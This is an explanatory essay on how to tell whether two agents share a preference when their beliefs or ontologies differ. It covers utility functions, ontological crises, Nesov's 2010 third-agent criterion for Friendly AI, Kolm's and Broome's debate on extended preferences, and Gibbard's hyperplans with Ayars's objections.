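# When two agents share a preference, and how an agent with a simpler ontology can judge a more accurate one

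## Preferences, beliefs and ontologies

Two agents share a preference when they are trying to achieve the same thing. Decision theorists, philosophers and people who work on agent foundations (the study of what goal-directed systems, human or machine, have in common) all need a way to identify shared preferences. This is hard because agents also differ in what they believe and in the terms they use to describe the world. Under one test, from online discussions around 2010, two agents have the same preference if they would prescribe the same actions and thoughts for any third agent. An immediate objection was that an agent with a crude picture of the world may give bad advice to a better-informed one even when both want the same thing.

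The question arose in discussions of how to give an AI human preferences, a problem known as "Friendly AI" or FAI. Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* credits the term to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who used it in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* for a benevolent AI. A designer who hopes to copy a human preference into a machine has to know what would count as a copy, and the machine may well describe the world in terms that no human uses.

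### The basic terms

An *agent*, on the definition of de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, is anyone or anything that acts so as to reach a goal. A woman deciding whether to take an umbrella on her walk is an agent. Her *preference* is what she is trying to achieve, as distinct from what she believes: she would rather come home dry than wet. A *belief* is a view about how the world is or how likely something is, so "it will probably rain" is one of her beliefs and no part of her preference. Her *epistemic state* is everything she knows and believes at a given moment, for example the forecast she heard at breakfast, the dark cloud over the hill and the whereabouts of the umbrella, all together. (The 2010 discussion stretched this term to cover everything an agent is as a mind.)

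A *strategy* is a rule that specifies an agent's output for every input it could receive. If the forecast were the walker's only input, "take the umbrella when the forecast mentions rain, otherwise leave it" would be a strategy. It would specify what to do when the forecast mentions rain, even in a year when no forecast did. An *ontology* is the set of objects, properties and distinctions an agent uses to describe the world. The walker's ontology includes rain, coats and puddles, while a meteorologist may describe the same afternoon in terms of pressure gradients and droplet sizes.

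The standard example of an agent with an inhuman preference is the *paperclip maximizer*, whose only aim is to make paperclips. Its beliefs may all be correct, and it may know more about physics and people than anyone alive, but it uses that knowledge only to make paperclips.

### Utility functions

In the simplest models, a preference is a ranking of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who likes Bangkok better than Amsterdam, and Cardiff better than Bangkok. A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. If only the order matters, Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff can be assigned 0, 1 and 2, or equally well 0, 1 and 500.

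A ranking alone is not enough to guide choices that involve risk. For example, the traveller's ranking of the cities doesn't determine whether to take Bangkok for certain or a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used such choices to measure how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another. Their method is to find the chance of Cardiff at which the traveller is indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, then on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok is at 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

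Somebody else might like a scale that runs from 1 to 5. On that scale Bangkok gets 4, and each new number is four times the old one plus one: u′ = 4u + 1. Nothing about the traveller has changed. More generally, take any utility function u and replace it by u′ = au + b, where a is positive. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of each prize's utility times its probability, and since the probabilities add up to 1,

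Σ p(au + b) = a Σ pu + b.

Every lottery's score undergoes the same stretch and the same shift. Whichever lottery came out ahead before still comes out ahead, and an agent who maximizes expected utility makes the same choices. (A negative a would turn the ranking upside down, which is why the factor has to be positive.)

Conversely, two utility functions that rank every lottery alike can differ only in a scale factor and a constant, because once two outcomes have their numbers, the points of indifference fix all the others. Squaring the numbers keeps the three cities in order but changes the preference. Bangkok moves from 3/4 down to 9/16, so a traveller with those utilities would give it up for the three-in-four lottery. To preserve the preference, the ratios between intervals must stay the same. In Arbital's *Utility function*, no ice cream has utility 0, vanilla 5 and chocolate 8. The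 step from vanilla to chocolate is 60% as large as the step from nothing to vanilla, and doubling all the numbers or adding 5 to each leaves that ratio unchanged.

This gives the familiar test for sameness of preference. List the outcomes, write down the two agents' utility functions u_A and u_B, and see whether there are constants a > 0 and b such that

u_B(x) = a · u_A(x) + b for every outcome x.

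The test ignores how strongly the agents feel. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, one traveller may love Cardiff while another merely dislikes it less than the alternatives, and they can still pass. The test also idealizes the agents. According to *Values*, an introductory text on agent foundations, most things one might consider agents have no genuine utility function, and many philosophers deny that rationality requires anyone to be able to compare every pair of outcomes. Even if both agents have perfect utility functions, the words "for every outcome x" leave a gap in the test.

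### Agents with no common list of outcomes

Suppose an agent values souls. It assigns utility 1 to the outcome "every soul is saved", 1/2 to "half of all souls are saved" and 0 to "no soul is saved". A second agent's ontology contains only particles. Its outcomes are arrangements of particles, each a very long list of positions and velocities, and its utility function assigns a number to each arrangement. Do the two agents have the same preference?

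The test requires an x that both functions accept. The first function takes statements about how many souls are saved, such as "every soul is saved", and the second takes arrangements of particles, given as lists of positions and velocities. Neither function has a value for the other's inputs, so the equation is undefined for these two agents rather than false. The test therefore could not show whether they share a preference even if they sat with the same dying man every night and did exactly the same things for him.

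The same failure can happen inside a single machine. In *ontological crisis in humans*, Wei Dai imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its utility function takes everyday objects as input, described by their shapes and colours. A prankster replaces the robot's world model with modern particle physics, and the robot crashes with a domain error because its utility function now receives particles instead of coins. de Blanc similarly describes an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and which understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If this agent is given a quantum ontology, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it is no longer obvious how it should score any state. Unless we can say what the robot's old utility function means after the change, we can't say whether a second robot, built with the new physics from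 the start, has the same preference as the first.

Souls are in one respect too easy an example. LessWrong's *ontological crisis* gives a believer's loss of faith in God as the human example of such a break. Dai, in *ontological crisis in humans*, doubts that this break is severe, because an ontology without gods is the old ontology with the number of gods set to zero. By the same reasoning, an agent that values souls could make sense of a neighbour who believes in people but not in souls, since the neighbour's outcomes all appear on its own list, under "no souls". There is no such overlap with the particle agent, whose list leaves out people as well as souls.

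Milder mismatches are normal. An agent's values have to refer to its own model of the world, and *Values* describes such a model as usually an enormously simplified picture that loses information. Two agents in the same world will typically simplify it differently.

The actual states of the world can't serve directly as the common list, because neither agent's utility function takes them as input. Someone would first have to translate both preferences into the true ontology, if anyone has it. De Blanc proposed a method for translating utility functions between simple models, but called it ad hoc.

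What the agents see and hear looks more promising, since two agents can watch the same screen. But agreement about observations settles less than one might hope, as the set-up of *Natural Latents* (2025) makes plain. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of the same observable quantities X, and their predictions agree for every possible observation x:

P[X = x | M_A] = P[X = x | M_B].

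Here M_A is Alice's model and M_B is Bob's. Even if the two models make the same predictions about X, they may contain completely different *latent variables*, the unobserved quantities each agent uses to explain what it observes. Alice's could be souls and Bob's particles, and as long as their predictions matched, no observation of X would count against one model more than the other.

Preferences mostly concern the latent part. An agent that values souls wants souls to be saved, not just a screen that displays "all souls saved". One can define a utility function on sensory input alone, as in Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical model of a universal agent that maximizes the values arriving on its reward channel. de Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about how it changes its environment, and any reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. Comparing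 two agents by their preferences over input would leave out most of what either is trying to achieve.

### Agents with one aim and different beliefs

If outcomes are so hard to match, one might look at what the agents do. In economics, revealed-preference theory takes a preference to be the ranking implicit in a person's choices. Hausman (2011), in *Revealed-Preference Theory*, argued that economists do not and cannot work with this notion, though some think they do. The preferences economists use are subjective states, which determine choices only together with beliefs.

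A small decision table about a stroll in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows the difficulty. The utilities in brackets are illustrative.

| | No rain | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Stroll without umbrella | very comfortable (10) | miserable and wet (0) |
| Stroll with umbrella | comfortable (7) | comfortable (7) |

Ann and Ben both have exactly these utilities. Ann puts the chance of rain at 10%, so going without the umbrella has an expected utility of 9, against 7 for taking it, and she leaves it at home. Ben puts the chance at 60%, so going without has an expected utility of only 4, and he takes the umbrella. They share a preference but behave differently because their beliefs differ. Cass hates carrying things so much that a stroll with an umbrella has a utility of only 2 for her. She takes an umbrella only if she thinks the chance of rain is above 80%, but today she puts it at 90%,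 so she takes one (2 against 1). An observer who judged preferences by behaviour would group Ben with Cass, even though Ben shares his preference with Ann.

Two agents can share even a large aim and act differently because their beliefs differ. Two paperclip maximizers will send their diggers in opposite directions if one believes the iron ore lies to the north and the other believes it lies to the south. A human mining company may dig right next to one of them, even though it wants steel for hospitals.

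A single choice mixes belief with preference, but an agent's behaviour across many choices might separate them. Leonard Savage proved a theorem to this effect in 1954. He treated an act as any assignment of outcomes to states of the world, such as the two rows of the table. If an agent's ranking of all such acts satisfies his axioms, the ranking determines a unique probability function for the agent's beliefs and a utility function for its desires, which is unique up to a positive scale factor and a constant. Given Ann's and Ben's full rankings, one could separate their forecasts from their utilities and find that their utilities are the same.

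Savage's ranking has to include acts that nobody could perform, such as one that brings a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains, so it couldn't be obtained by observing people. He also assumes a set of states and a set of outcomes from the start. The agent that values souls and the agent with only particles would each have their own sets, and the theorem would yield two utility functions that still have no argument x in common.

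Behaviour misled the observer of Ann, Ben and Cass because each of them acted on a different forecast. The observer can hold the forecast fixed by asking all three what someone who puts the chance of rain at 60% should do. Ann's and Ben's utilities favour taking the umbrella (7 against 4), and Cass's favour leaving it (4 against 2). Ann and Ben therefore give the same advice and Cass gives different advice, which correctly reflects their preferences. Another forecast could hide the difference, since all three would recommend taking the umbrella at a 90% chance of rain and leaving it at home at 10%. Their advice differs only for forecasts between 30% and 80%, which is a reason to ask about many agents in many states, and in the limit about all of them.

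An agent that values souls and an agent whose ontology contains only particles can both judge whether a nurse, with a certain patient and certain information, should raise the dose of morphine. One would decide for the sake of a soul and the other for the sake of an arrangement of particles, but a yes from one is the same answer as a yes from the other, so comparing their answers doesn't require matching outcomes between their ontologies.

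## Agreement about what a third agent should do

Vladimir Nesov, who was writing a blog on Friendly AI, proposed this way of comparing agents in 2010, in the comments under *The problem of pseudofriendliness*. That anonymous LessWrong post tried to split the Friendly AI problem into easier parts. The commenter rwallace had argued that no human has a preference precise enough to copy, since people choose inconsistently and often change what they want. Nesov replied that by an agent's preference he meant what the agent would want on reflection, with unlimited computing power, and not its wants or likes. This preference might be far from what the agent now believes it wants.

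Another commenter, whpearson, asked whether a religious believer with a fixed preference could stop believing in souls and sign up for cryonics, the freezing of bodies after death in the hope of later revival. If not, a fixed preference seemed bad to have. whpearson also doubted that anyone could have a fixed preference without a fixed ontology. Nesov replied that he had a satisfactory solution to this "ontology problem", at least for Friendly AI. Roughly, two agents have the same preference if they agree on what should be done or thought in each epistemic state.

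The definition does not refer to the real world, so the two agents need no common description of it. The designers of an AI only have to duplicate a human preference, not understand it. Under this definition, the believer's preference can also stay the same when the believer stops believing in souls, because it lists what to do in each state. The list may pair belief in souls with an ordinary burial and lack of belief with a cryonics contract.

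Elsewhere in the thread Nesov added that the agents must agree "on reflection, which is not actually available". They may look for the best action in different ways, as long as they are working on the same problem. For example, a quick paperclip maximizer and a slow one would often give a digger different advice after a minute's thought, but they need only agree if both could think for as long as they liked.

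### From epistemic states to third agents

whpearson wanted to know how to separate the epistemic state of a self-modifying mind from the rest of it, and whether an agent's knowledge of its own goals belonged to that state. Nesov's reply was that "everything you are (as a mind) is epistemic state". This confused whpearson. Anyone in exactly my epistemic state would then have exactly my mind, and if minds are deterministic, would surely have my preference too. Perhaps Nesov meant something else, and whpearson offered a formula:

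for all C: action/thought(A, C) = action/thought(B, C) → same_preference(A, B).

Here A, B and C are agents, and action/thought(A, C) stands for what A thinks C should do and think. whpearson gave the example that two humans will somewhat agree on what a dog should do, depending on what the dog knows.

Nesov suggested that it was "more like" this:

action/thought(A, A) = action/thought(B, B) → same_preference(A, B).

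This self-directed formula has each agent judge only what it should do itself. Nesov said he didn't understand why whpearson had introduced C, so he wasn't sure his reply would help. He was thinking of agents as programs isolated from the world, with preferences only about their own thoughts and actions. A few comments later, whpearson explained that C could stand for "different paperclipper states", and Nesov accepted the formula with C as an informal explanation of his idea.

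With this explanation, an agent in two different states counts as two different Cs. If an agent's whole mind is its epistemic state, a list of all possible minds is also a list of all possible epistemic states, so agreement about every C is the same as agreement about every state. From here on, P(A, C) is short for action/thought(A, C).

### Testing the formulas

Suppose a warden wants a barn to stand and an arsonist wants it to burn. It is raining, so no fire can start, and both wait. Each thinks waiting is what he himself should do, so as far as actions go, P(warden, warden) = P(arsonist, arsonist). By the self-directed formula, they have the same preference.

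We can now ask both agents what C, a farmhand in the barn with a lit lamp and a bucket of water, should do. Each column of the table is a different state C might be in.

| Judge | C believes the hay is soaked | C believes the hay is dry | C sees smoke in the hay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warden | wait | carry the lamp outside | pour the water |
| Exact copy of the warden | wait | carry the lamp outside | pour the water |
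| Arsonist | wait | drop the lamp in the hay | wait |

The warden and the arsonist agree about a farmhand who believes the hay is soaked and disagree about the other two. One disagreement is enough to fail the test, which requires agreement about every C. The table leaves out thoughts, which could reveal the difference between the two men sooner. Both would want the farmhand to wait while the hay is wet, but the arsonist might also want him to think about where to buy paraffin. Including thoughts would also make the self-directed formula give the right result here, unless both men had decided to sleep until the rain stopped.

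The warden's exact copy passes under all three versions, because a deterministic mind gives the same answer to the same question. The self-directed formula becomes unreliable once the copy is inexact. Ann and Ben from the umbrella example share a preference, but they don't match under the self-directed formula, because Ann would choose to leave the umbrella at home and Ben would choose to take it. The formula with C correctly matches them.

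The self-directed formula makes more sense for the sealed-off programs Nesov had in mind. If P(A, A) is a complete strategy, with an output for every possible input, then the warden's and the arsonist's strategies differ on the input "smoke in the hay", so the formula would distinguish the two even on a wet night.

If a human and a paperclip maximizer each had a coil of steel wire, the human would make surgical staples and the maximizer would make paperclips, so their preferences don't match even under the self-directed formula. But this difference shows only because they have the wire. If each were alone in a burning room with one door, both would go for the door.

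Suppose two neighbours agree that a dog should stay on the pavement when it hears a car and drink when it is thirsty, but disagree about whether it should bark when it hears the postman. They "somewhat agree", but the formula needs complete agreement, and a dog that hears the postman is a C on which they differ. Even if they agreed about every dog in every state, they might still want opposite sides to win an election. Their agreement about dogs would not reveal this, because dogs don't vote. To reveal a difference in preference, the third agents have to include some who face a choice where that difference matters.

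### What the formula needs to become a test

By the usual convention of logic, "for all C" governs everything to its right. On that reading, agreement about any single C is enough for two agents to have the same preference, and the warden and the arsonist would pass because of the soaked hay. whpearson clearly meant agreement about every C, so the formula needs brackets:

(for all C: P(A, C) = P(B, C)) → same_preference(A, B).

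The arrow still points only one way. Agreement about every C is a sufficient condition for having the same preference, and nothing follows from disagreement. The warden and the arsonist quarrel about the smoke, but the formula doesn't entitle anyone to conclude that their preferences differ. A test has to be able to give the answer "no", and for this the arrow must run in both directions:

same_preference(A, B) ↔ for all C: P(A, C) = P(B, C).

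The full third-agent criterion adds the claim that agents with the same preference never disagree about what any agent should do. This is false if the judges rely on their own beliefs. For example, two paperclip maximizers who disagree about where the iron ore is would send the same digger in opposite directions. The judges therefore have to work from what C knows, as Nesov's phrase "in each epistemic state" and whpearson's remark about the dog both suggest.

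Given a fixed range of third agents, each judge has a list of prescriptions, one for every C. (The philosopher Allan Gibbard's *hyperplan*, a plan that covers every situation anyone could be in, is a similar list.) Two judges agree about every C when their lists are identical. This makes agreement about every C an *equivalence relation*, which means that every judge agrees with itself, that if A agrees with B then B agrees with A, and that if A agrees with B and B with D then A agrees with D. An equivalence relation sorts agents into groups so that each agent belongs to exactly one, and "has the same preference as" should sort them this way too.

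Agreement would not be transitive under a more lenient standard. If two judges could differ about one C in a hundred and still count as agreeing, A might differ from B about one case and B from D about another, so that A and D differed about two. A would then share a preference with B, and B with D, but A would not share one with D. The same problem arises if a judge with no view about smoke counts as agreeing with everyone, because that judge may agree with both the warden and the arsonist, who disagree with each other. P must therefore give some answer for every C, or "no view" must count as an answer that differs from all the others.

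Adding third agents can split a group but never merge two, because lists that already differ will still differ when they are longer. If C always believes the hay is soaked, the warden and the arsonist are in one group. With two possible actions for each C, a single C can sort judges into at most 2 groups, and ten Cs into at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024. With no third agents, all judges would trivially agree. How much two judges must agree on to share a preference therefore depends on which third agents count as possible. A range that contains only a paperclip maximizer's states, as in whpearson's explanation, may well separate a human from a paperclip maximizer. But it could also group together two people who would stop every paperclip maximizer in the same way and agree about nothing else.

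P also has to allow for ties. The warden may think that water and a wet blanket are equally good for smouldering hay. If P has to return a single action, a warden who says "water" will appear to disagree with a like-minded colleague who says "blanket". P(A, C) should therefore be the set of all actions that A would permit C to take, and two judges agree when these sets are the same. Overlapping sets are not enough, because overlap is not an equivalence relation. Suppose the barn's owner permits only the blanket, because water would spoil the hay, and the farmhand's mother permits only the water, because using a blanket would bring him too close to the fire. The warden's set overlaps with both of theirs, but the owner's and the mother's sets have nothing in common.

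A set of permitted actions contains only a judge's top choices. Asking about a C who lacks the best option, such as a farmhand with neither water nor blanket, shows how the judge ranks the rest. Asking about lotteries also shows how far apart the judge places the options. Suppose C can trade Bangkok for a lottery with a 65% chance of Cardiff and a 35% chance of Amsterdam. A judge who puts Bangkok 3/4 of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff would tell C to keep Bangkok, while a judge who puts it 9/16 of the way would tell C to take the lottery.

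### The collapse argument

whpearson had a more serious worry, which no bracket can mend. whpearson reasoned that anyone with the whole mind of a paperclip maximizer would want to make paperclips, and that a paperclip maximizer in whpearson's epistemic state would want what whpearson wants. It seemed to follow that all agents share one preference. The argument runs as follows:

1. Everything an agent is as a mind is its epistemic state.
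2. What A prescribes for C is what A would do in C's epistemic state.
3. If A were in C's whole epistemic state, A would have C's mind and would do what C does.
4. So what A prescribes for C is what C does anyway.
5. The same goes for B and every other judge. All judges therefore agree about every C, and all agents have the same preference.

The third step follows from the first if minds are deterministic, and the rest of the argument is valid. But if everyone prescribes for C whatever C does, no agent ever does anything it shouldn't. For example, the warden would approve of a farmhand dropping his lamp in dry hay. The argument also implies that an agent never falls short of its own preference, although Nesov said in the same thread that a system's actions are not optimal by its own preference.

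Nesov admitted that a technical statement of his definition "needs work", but he thought the idea was clear. A human and a paperclip maximizer disagree about what the maximizer should do when it is in a given state. If each again has a coil of wire, the human thinks both should make staples, and the maximizer thinks both should make paperclips. If the collapse argument were right, they would agree that the human should make staples and the maximizer should make paperclips.

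Nesov's reply rejects the premise that A's prescription for C is what A would do in C's epistemic state. A judge can take C's state as part of the facts of the case and still judge by its own preference. For example, a parole officer may be quite sure that if he had a certain burglar's whole mind, he would climb through the open window. That is a prediction about the burglar, and the officer still thinks the burglar should walk past, even if he knows nothing about the house that the burglar doesn't.

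It is also possible to keep this premise and reject the claim that an agent's whole mind is its epistemic state. In the narrower, everyday sense, an epistemic state contains only what an agent knows and believes. With the burglar's knowledge and his own aims, the officer would walk past the window, so what he would do in the burglar's state is what he prescribes. The collapse argument then fails at its third step, because having C's knowledge doesn't give A the whole of C's mind. For agents with utility functions one can write this down as

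P(A, C) = the action a that maximizes Σ p_C(x | a) · u_A(x),

where p_C(x | a) is the probability that C assigns to outcome x after action a, and u_A is A's utility function. C supplies the probabilities and A supplies the utilities.

The formula requires a clean division of each mind into beliefs and aims, which whpearson had asked for and Nesov had declined to provide. It isn't obvious whether an agent's knowledge of its own goals would count as a belief or an aim. The formula also requires outcomes x that appear both in C's beliefs and in A's utility function, and an agent that values souls shares no such outcomes with an agent whose ontology contains only particles. Nesov's wider sense of "epistemic state" avoids the division, but makes it unclear how a judge would derive a prescription from C's state. His example is a good reason to reject the premise about what A would do in C's state,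 but it leaves open how A's prescriptions are determined instead.

### Kolm's fundamental preference

Welfare economists had encountered a similar argument to the collapse argument long before. They wanted to compare how well off different people are, and many of them thought that preferences were the only evidence. The economist John Harsanyi proposed using *extended preferences*, which rank being one person in one situation against being another person in another. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman 2016) gives an example in which Makena prefers meat and Laurence prefers fish. Makena can also rank eating meat as Makena, with Makena's preferences, against eating fish as Laurence, with Laurence's preferences. If everybody ranked such alternatives the same way, their common ranking could measure who is better off.

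In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, Adler (2014) quotes Harsanyi's account of how people form these rankings. They imagine themselves in another person's position, with that person's taste, education, social background and psychological makeup, and ask what they would then prefer. This is very close to asking what A would do in C's epistemic state.

Nothing so far implies that everyone's extended preferences are the same. Serge-Christophe Kolm argued in 1972 that they must be, in a passage that Broome (1993), *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, quotes and rejects. Kolm reasoned that if two people's preferences differ, something about the people must cause the difference, and this cause can be included in the object of the preference. Suppose one person prefers adventure and another prefers quiet because they grew up differently. They can instead compare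 an adventurous life, together with an adventurer's upbringing and tastes, with a quiet life and the upbringing and tastes that go with it. Kolm concluded that once every cause of disagreement is included in this way, the resulting preferences "are necessarily identical", and he called the result the "fundamental preference" of the members of a society. Kenneth Arrow similarly thought that everyone should have the same utility function if the list of goods includes the ability to enjoy wine as well as the wine.

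Broome's answer turns on the difference between what a preference is about and what causes it. Suppose a person's preferences between comfort c and excitement e depend on the person's age t:

U(c, e; t) = (t/100) · log c + (1 − t/100) · log e.

Suppose a comfortable life has c = 100 and e = 10, and an exciting life has c = 10 and e = 100. With logarithms to base 10, the comfortable life scores 1.25 at age 25 and the exciting life 1.75, so a person of 25 prefers excitement. At 75 the scores are reversed and the person prefers comfort. The comfortable life's score rises from 1.25 to 1.75, but this doesn't mean that anyone likes getting older. Multiplying every score by 100/t leaves the ranking at each age unchanged, yet the comfortable life's score now falls from 5 at age 25 to about 2.3 at age 75. The formula therefore contains no preference about age. Age is a cause of the preference, and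 the semicolon in U(c, e; t) separates it from the objects c and e.

In the same way, one could write a single function for all of humanity by putting everything that shapes a person's preferences after the semicolon. The function would be the same for everyone, but it would still contain a different ranking for each set of causes, just as U contains one ranking for people of 25 and the opposite ranking for people of 75. Determinism implies only that people subject to the same causes have the same preferences. Nesov accepted this part of whpearson's reasoning at once, agreeing that an exact copy of you has your preference.

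Broome prefers the life of an academic, with an academic's characteristics, to the life of a financial adviser, with a financial adviser's characteristics, because an academic has some small chance of contributing to knowledge. He knows he wouldn't value knowledge in the same way if he were a financial adviser, but he ranks both lives by the values he has, and he expects a financial adviser to rank them the other way. Kolm seems to have thought that people can escape the influence of a cause by contemplating it as an object, which Broome calls "a fantasy". Adding the causes of people's preferences to the descriptions of the lives doesn't remove the disagreement. As Greaves and Lederman point out in a similar case, the causes that make someone prefer an academic life also make that person prefer an academic life that includes a taste for academia and all the causes of that taste.

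Broome shows that scoring every life with the utility function of the person who lives it doesn't produce a ranking that represents anyone's preferences. If an academic's life scores higher than a financial adviser's, the two scores normally come from different utility functions, and everyone alive could still prefer the life with the lower score. The collapse argument wrongly switches judges in the same way. P(A, C) depends on a judge and a case, and putting A into C's whole state replaces the judge A with C. The result is P(C, C), whichever judge one starts with. P(C, C) is at best C's own view of what C should do, and A need not share it.

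Harsanyi also has an argument that doesn't mention causes, and it is even closer to whpearson's. If I had all the characteristics of another person, nothing of my own personality would be left. How good that person's life would be for me is therefore how good it is for that person, and the same is true of anybody else who might take my place. So if one such life would be better for me than another, it would be better for anyone. Broome accepts all of this and objects only to the last step, which says that everybody prefers what would be better for them, so everybody must have the same extended preferences. He and the financial adviser have different values, and he doubts that either of them is irrational, badly informed or objectively wrong. His objection parallels Nesov's reply, since one can grant that A with the whole of C's mind would be C and still deny that A's prescriptions follow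 from this.

Later work on extended preferences has mostly kept the judge separate from the person in the example. Adler objects that a judge may be unable to take on some of another person's attributes and still be herself. He proposes that judges rank lives out of care and concern for the people who live them, and he allows that caring judges may disagree. Greaves and Lederman see no difficulty in a preference for being someone else, since people can prefer things they know to be false. A sick woman can prefer to be cured even if she knows she will stay ill, and Makena can have preferences about being Laurence even though she knows she is Makena. Greaves and Lederman also reject the claim that everyone has the same extended preferences.

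Economists who believe that only one thing, such as happiness, makes a life good can resist Broome's objection to the last step. On their view there is always a fact about which of two lives is better, so he and the financial adviser cannot both be right. But two agents can agree completely about which lives are better for the people who live them without sharing a preference. A paperclip maximizer could accept that a nurse has a better life than a steelworker and still think that both should be making paperclips.

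## Deciding in another's place and deciding for another

What A "would have C do" can mean either what A plans to do if A turns out to be C, or what A decides that C is to do. Usually the two readings give the same answer. The warden, for instance, would carry the lamp outside if he were the farmhand, and would also have the farmhand carry it there. For selfish judges the answers differ, and the third-agent criterion then gives opposite results under the two readings.

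Both readings come from metaethics, the study of what moral and other normative judgments are. Their defenders are *expressivists*, who hold that the judgment that someone should do something is a practical state of mind, such as a preference or a plan, rather than a belief about a fact. On Allan Gibbard's account, a woman's conclusion that she should leave her marriage is a plan to leave it. But people also judge that their neighbour Mary should leave her marriage, and it is less obvious what they could be planning, since the marriage isn't theirs.

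Gibbard answers that they are planning for the case of being Mary, in exactly her situation. Ayars (2022), in *Deciding for Others*, calls this the *Subtle View*. She quotes Gibbard's example of Sherlock Holmes, who can't reach his landlady Mrs Hudson tonight. He can't settle what she will do by thinking about it, but he can still plan what to do in her plight. Ayars instead defends the *Simple View*, on which to judge that Mary should leave is to decide, for Mary, that she leave.

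The collapse argument does not refute the Subtle View, because a plan, like the parole officer's verdict on the burglar, is not a prediction. On Wednesday, a binge drinker may know that he will drink on Saturday and still decide not to.

### Hyperplans

A hyperplan is a plan for every possible situation, whereas most people have plans for only a few. Formally, it is a function h that takes a pair (w, i), where w is a possible world and i is a person in that world. Philosophers call such a pair a *centered world*, with i at its center. The value h(w, i) is the nonempty set of actions that the hyperplan permits i to perform in w.

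Ayars describes an ordinary, incomplete plan as a set of hyperplans, which one can think of as those the planner hasn't yet ruled out. Suppose Mary can only leave or stay, so that h(w, Mary) is {leave}, {stay} or {leave, stay}. Someone who judges that Mary should leave rules out every hyperplan except those with {leave}, and someone who judges that it is not the case that she should leave rules out exactly the hyperplans with {leave}. The two judgments are inconsistent because anyone who made both would have no hyperplans left.

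If judge A has settled on a single hyperplan h_A, then A's prescription P(A, C) can be read as h_A(w, C). Two judges agree about every C in every world when

h_A(w, C) = h_B(w, C) for all w and C,

that is, when they have the same hyperplan. This is very nearly the third-agent criterion. Hyperplans even handle ties in the same way, by permitting several actions. Gibbard (2006), in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, says that a person ought to do something when it is okay to do it and not okay not to. If several actions are okay, the person just has to pick one, and the picking is no part of the judgment. He also extends plans, in a broad sense, to what to think and feel, so hyperplans can cover the "thought" in action/thought(A, C) as well as the action.

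The match is less good where C lacks information. A hyperplan could permit Mary only to leave in a world where her husband keeps love letters in a locked drawer, and only to stay in a world where the drawer is empty. Mary can't follow such a plan if she has no idea what is in the drawer. To get the criterion's judgments "in each epistemic state", we have to add a condition:

h(w, C) = h(w′, C) whenever C is in the same epistemic state in w and in w′.

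A hyperplan that meets this condition contains one instruction for each state C can be in, just like the judges' lists of prescriptions.

No real judge has a complete hyperplan, and Nesov asked only that judges agree "on reflection". Gibbard relies on a similar idea when he argues from what people would accept if they filled in all their missing beliefs and plans without changing their minds. Morton, in *Gibbard's Principle of Commitment*, doubts that anyone could do this. Suppose someone knows that she has no opinion on whether Canada's next prime minister will be a woman. To complete her beliefs she has to add an opinion, but because she may not change her mind, she also has to keep believing that she has none. She would then believe, for example, that the next prime minister will be a woman and that she doesn't believe it.

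Morton also points out that many plans are reactions to the planner's limitations, so the plans of an unlimited planner are a poor guide for anyone else. For example, a forgetful man writes shopping lists that he wouldn't write if he had a perfect memory. Hyperplans can allow for this because they cover the case of being the forgetful man, and a planner with a perfect memory can still plan to write a list in that case. It is harder to see how reflection could complete a judge's plan without changing it. If it does change the plan, two judges who agree after reflecting may not have had the same preference before.

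### Objections to the Subtle View

Ayars's mildest objection is that nobody would bother to plan what to do in another person's place. Gibbard calls such planning a rehearsal for life, in which people settle in advance what to do in situations they may meet. But people also have views about what the president of Venezuela or a character in a fantasy novel should do, and Holmes can never be Mrs Hudson. Gibbard can reply that people have come to find this kind of planning fascinating in itself, and Ayars doesn't regard the objection as decisive. It matters even less for the third-agent criterion, which requires a judge's preference to determine what to do as C but doesn't require the judge to have ever thought about C.

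Her objection about disagreement is more serious. Two people in a coffee shop are gossiping about whether Mary should leave her marriage. The woman thinks she should, and the man denies it. They plainly disagree. But on the Subtle View, the woman has a plan that requires *her* to leave if she is Mary, and the man has a plan that permits *him* to stay if he is Mary. Neither plan forbids anything the other permits, because they are plans for different people. Ayars compares this to one person thinking "I am happy" and another thinking "I am not". Nobody could correctly think both at once, but the two people don't contradict each other.

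A defender of Gibbard needs some other account of disagreement, and Ayars mentions proposals by the philosophers Ridge and Beddor that might help. To test for shared preference, however, we only have to check whether the two hyperplans differ at the same centre, not whether the difference amounts to a contradiction. Suppose a swimmer plans to go to the beach today, and her neighbour plans either to go or to stay at home. Ayars says that people in such a case disagree about nothing. They could have the same hyperplan, which permits only the beach if one is the swimmer and permits both options if one is the neighbour.

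Ayars also argues that the Subtle View gets the subject of the gossip wrong. The two people in the coffee shop are talking about Mary, not themselves. The belief that Zoe is nervous is only about Zoe, while the belief that I would be nervous if I were Zoe is partly about me. Gibbard points out that people often give advice by saying "if I were you, I wouldn't do that". Ayars replies that imagining oneself in someone's place may simply be the easiest way to work out what that person should do, just as it may be for working out whether Zoe is nervous.

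This objection bears on the third-agent criterion. If a prescription for C is partly about the judge, two judges could have the same prescription for C and still want different things from C.

### Deciding for Mary

On the Simple View, the two gossips disagree in a straightforward way, because one has decided that Mary is to leave and the other permits her to stay. Their decisions are also only about Mary. One objection is that people don't seem able to decide for one another. Ayars answers with an example in which a diner asks a friend who knows the menu to tell him what to get. The friend considers the diner's tastes and budget and says, "You should get the burrito." If all goes well, the diner orders it, carrying out the decision his friend made.

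Most judgments about what other people should do don't move the person making them to act. One can judge that a stranger or an enemy should leave her marriage and do nothing to help her. Ayars explains this by distinguishing the person who makes a decision from the person who is supposed to carry it out. The neighbour's decision for Mary is supposed to move Mary, so it needn't move the neighbour. Ayars speaks of decisions rather than desires because a desire that Mary leave would move the neighbour to do something about it, and one can judge that people should do things without wanting them to.

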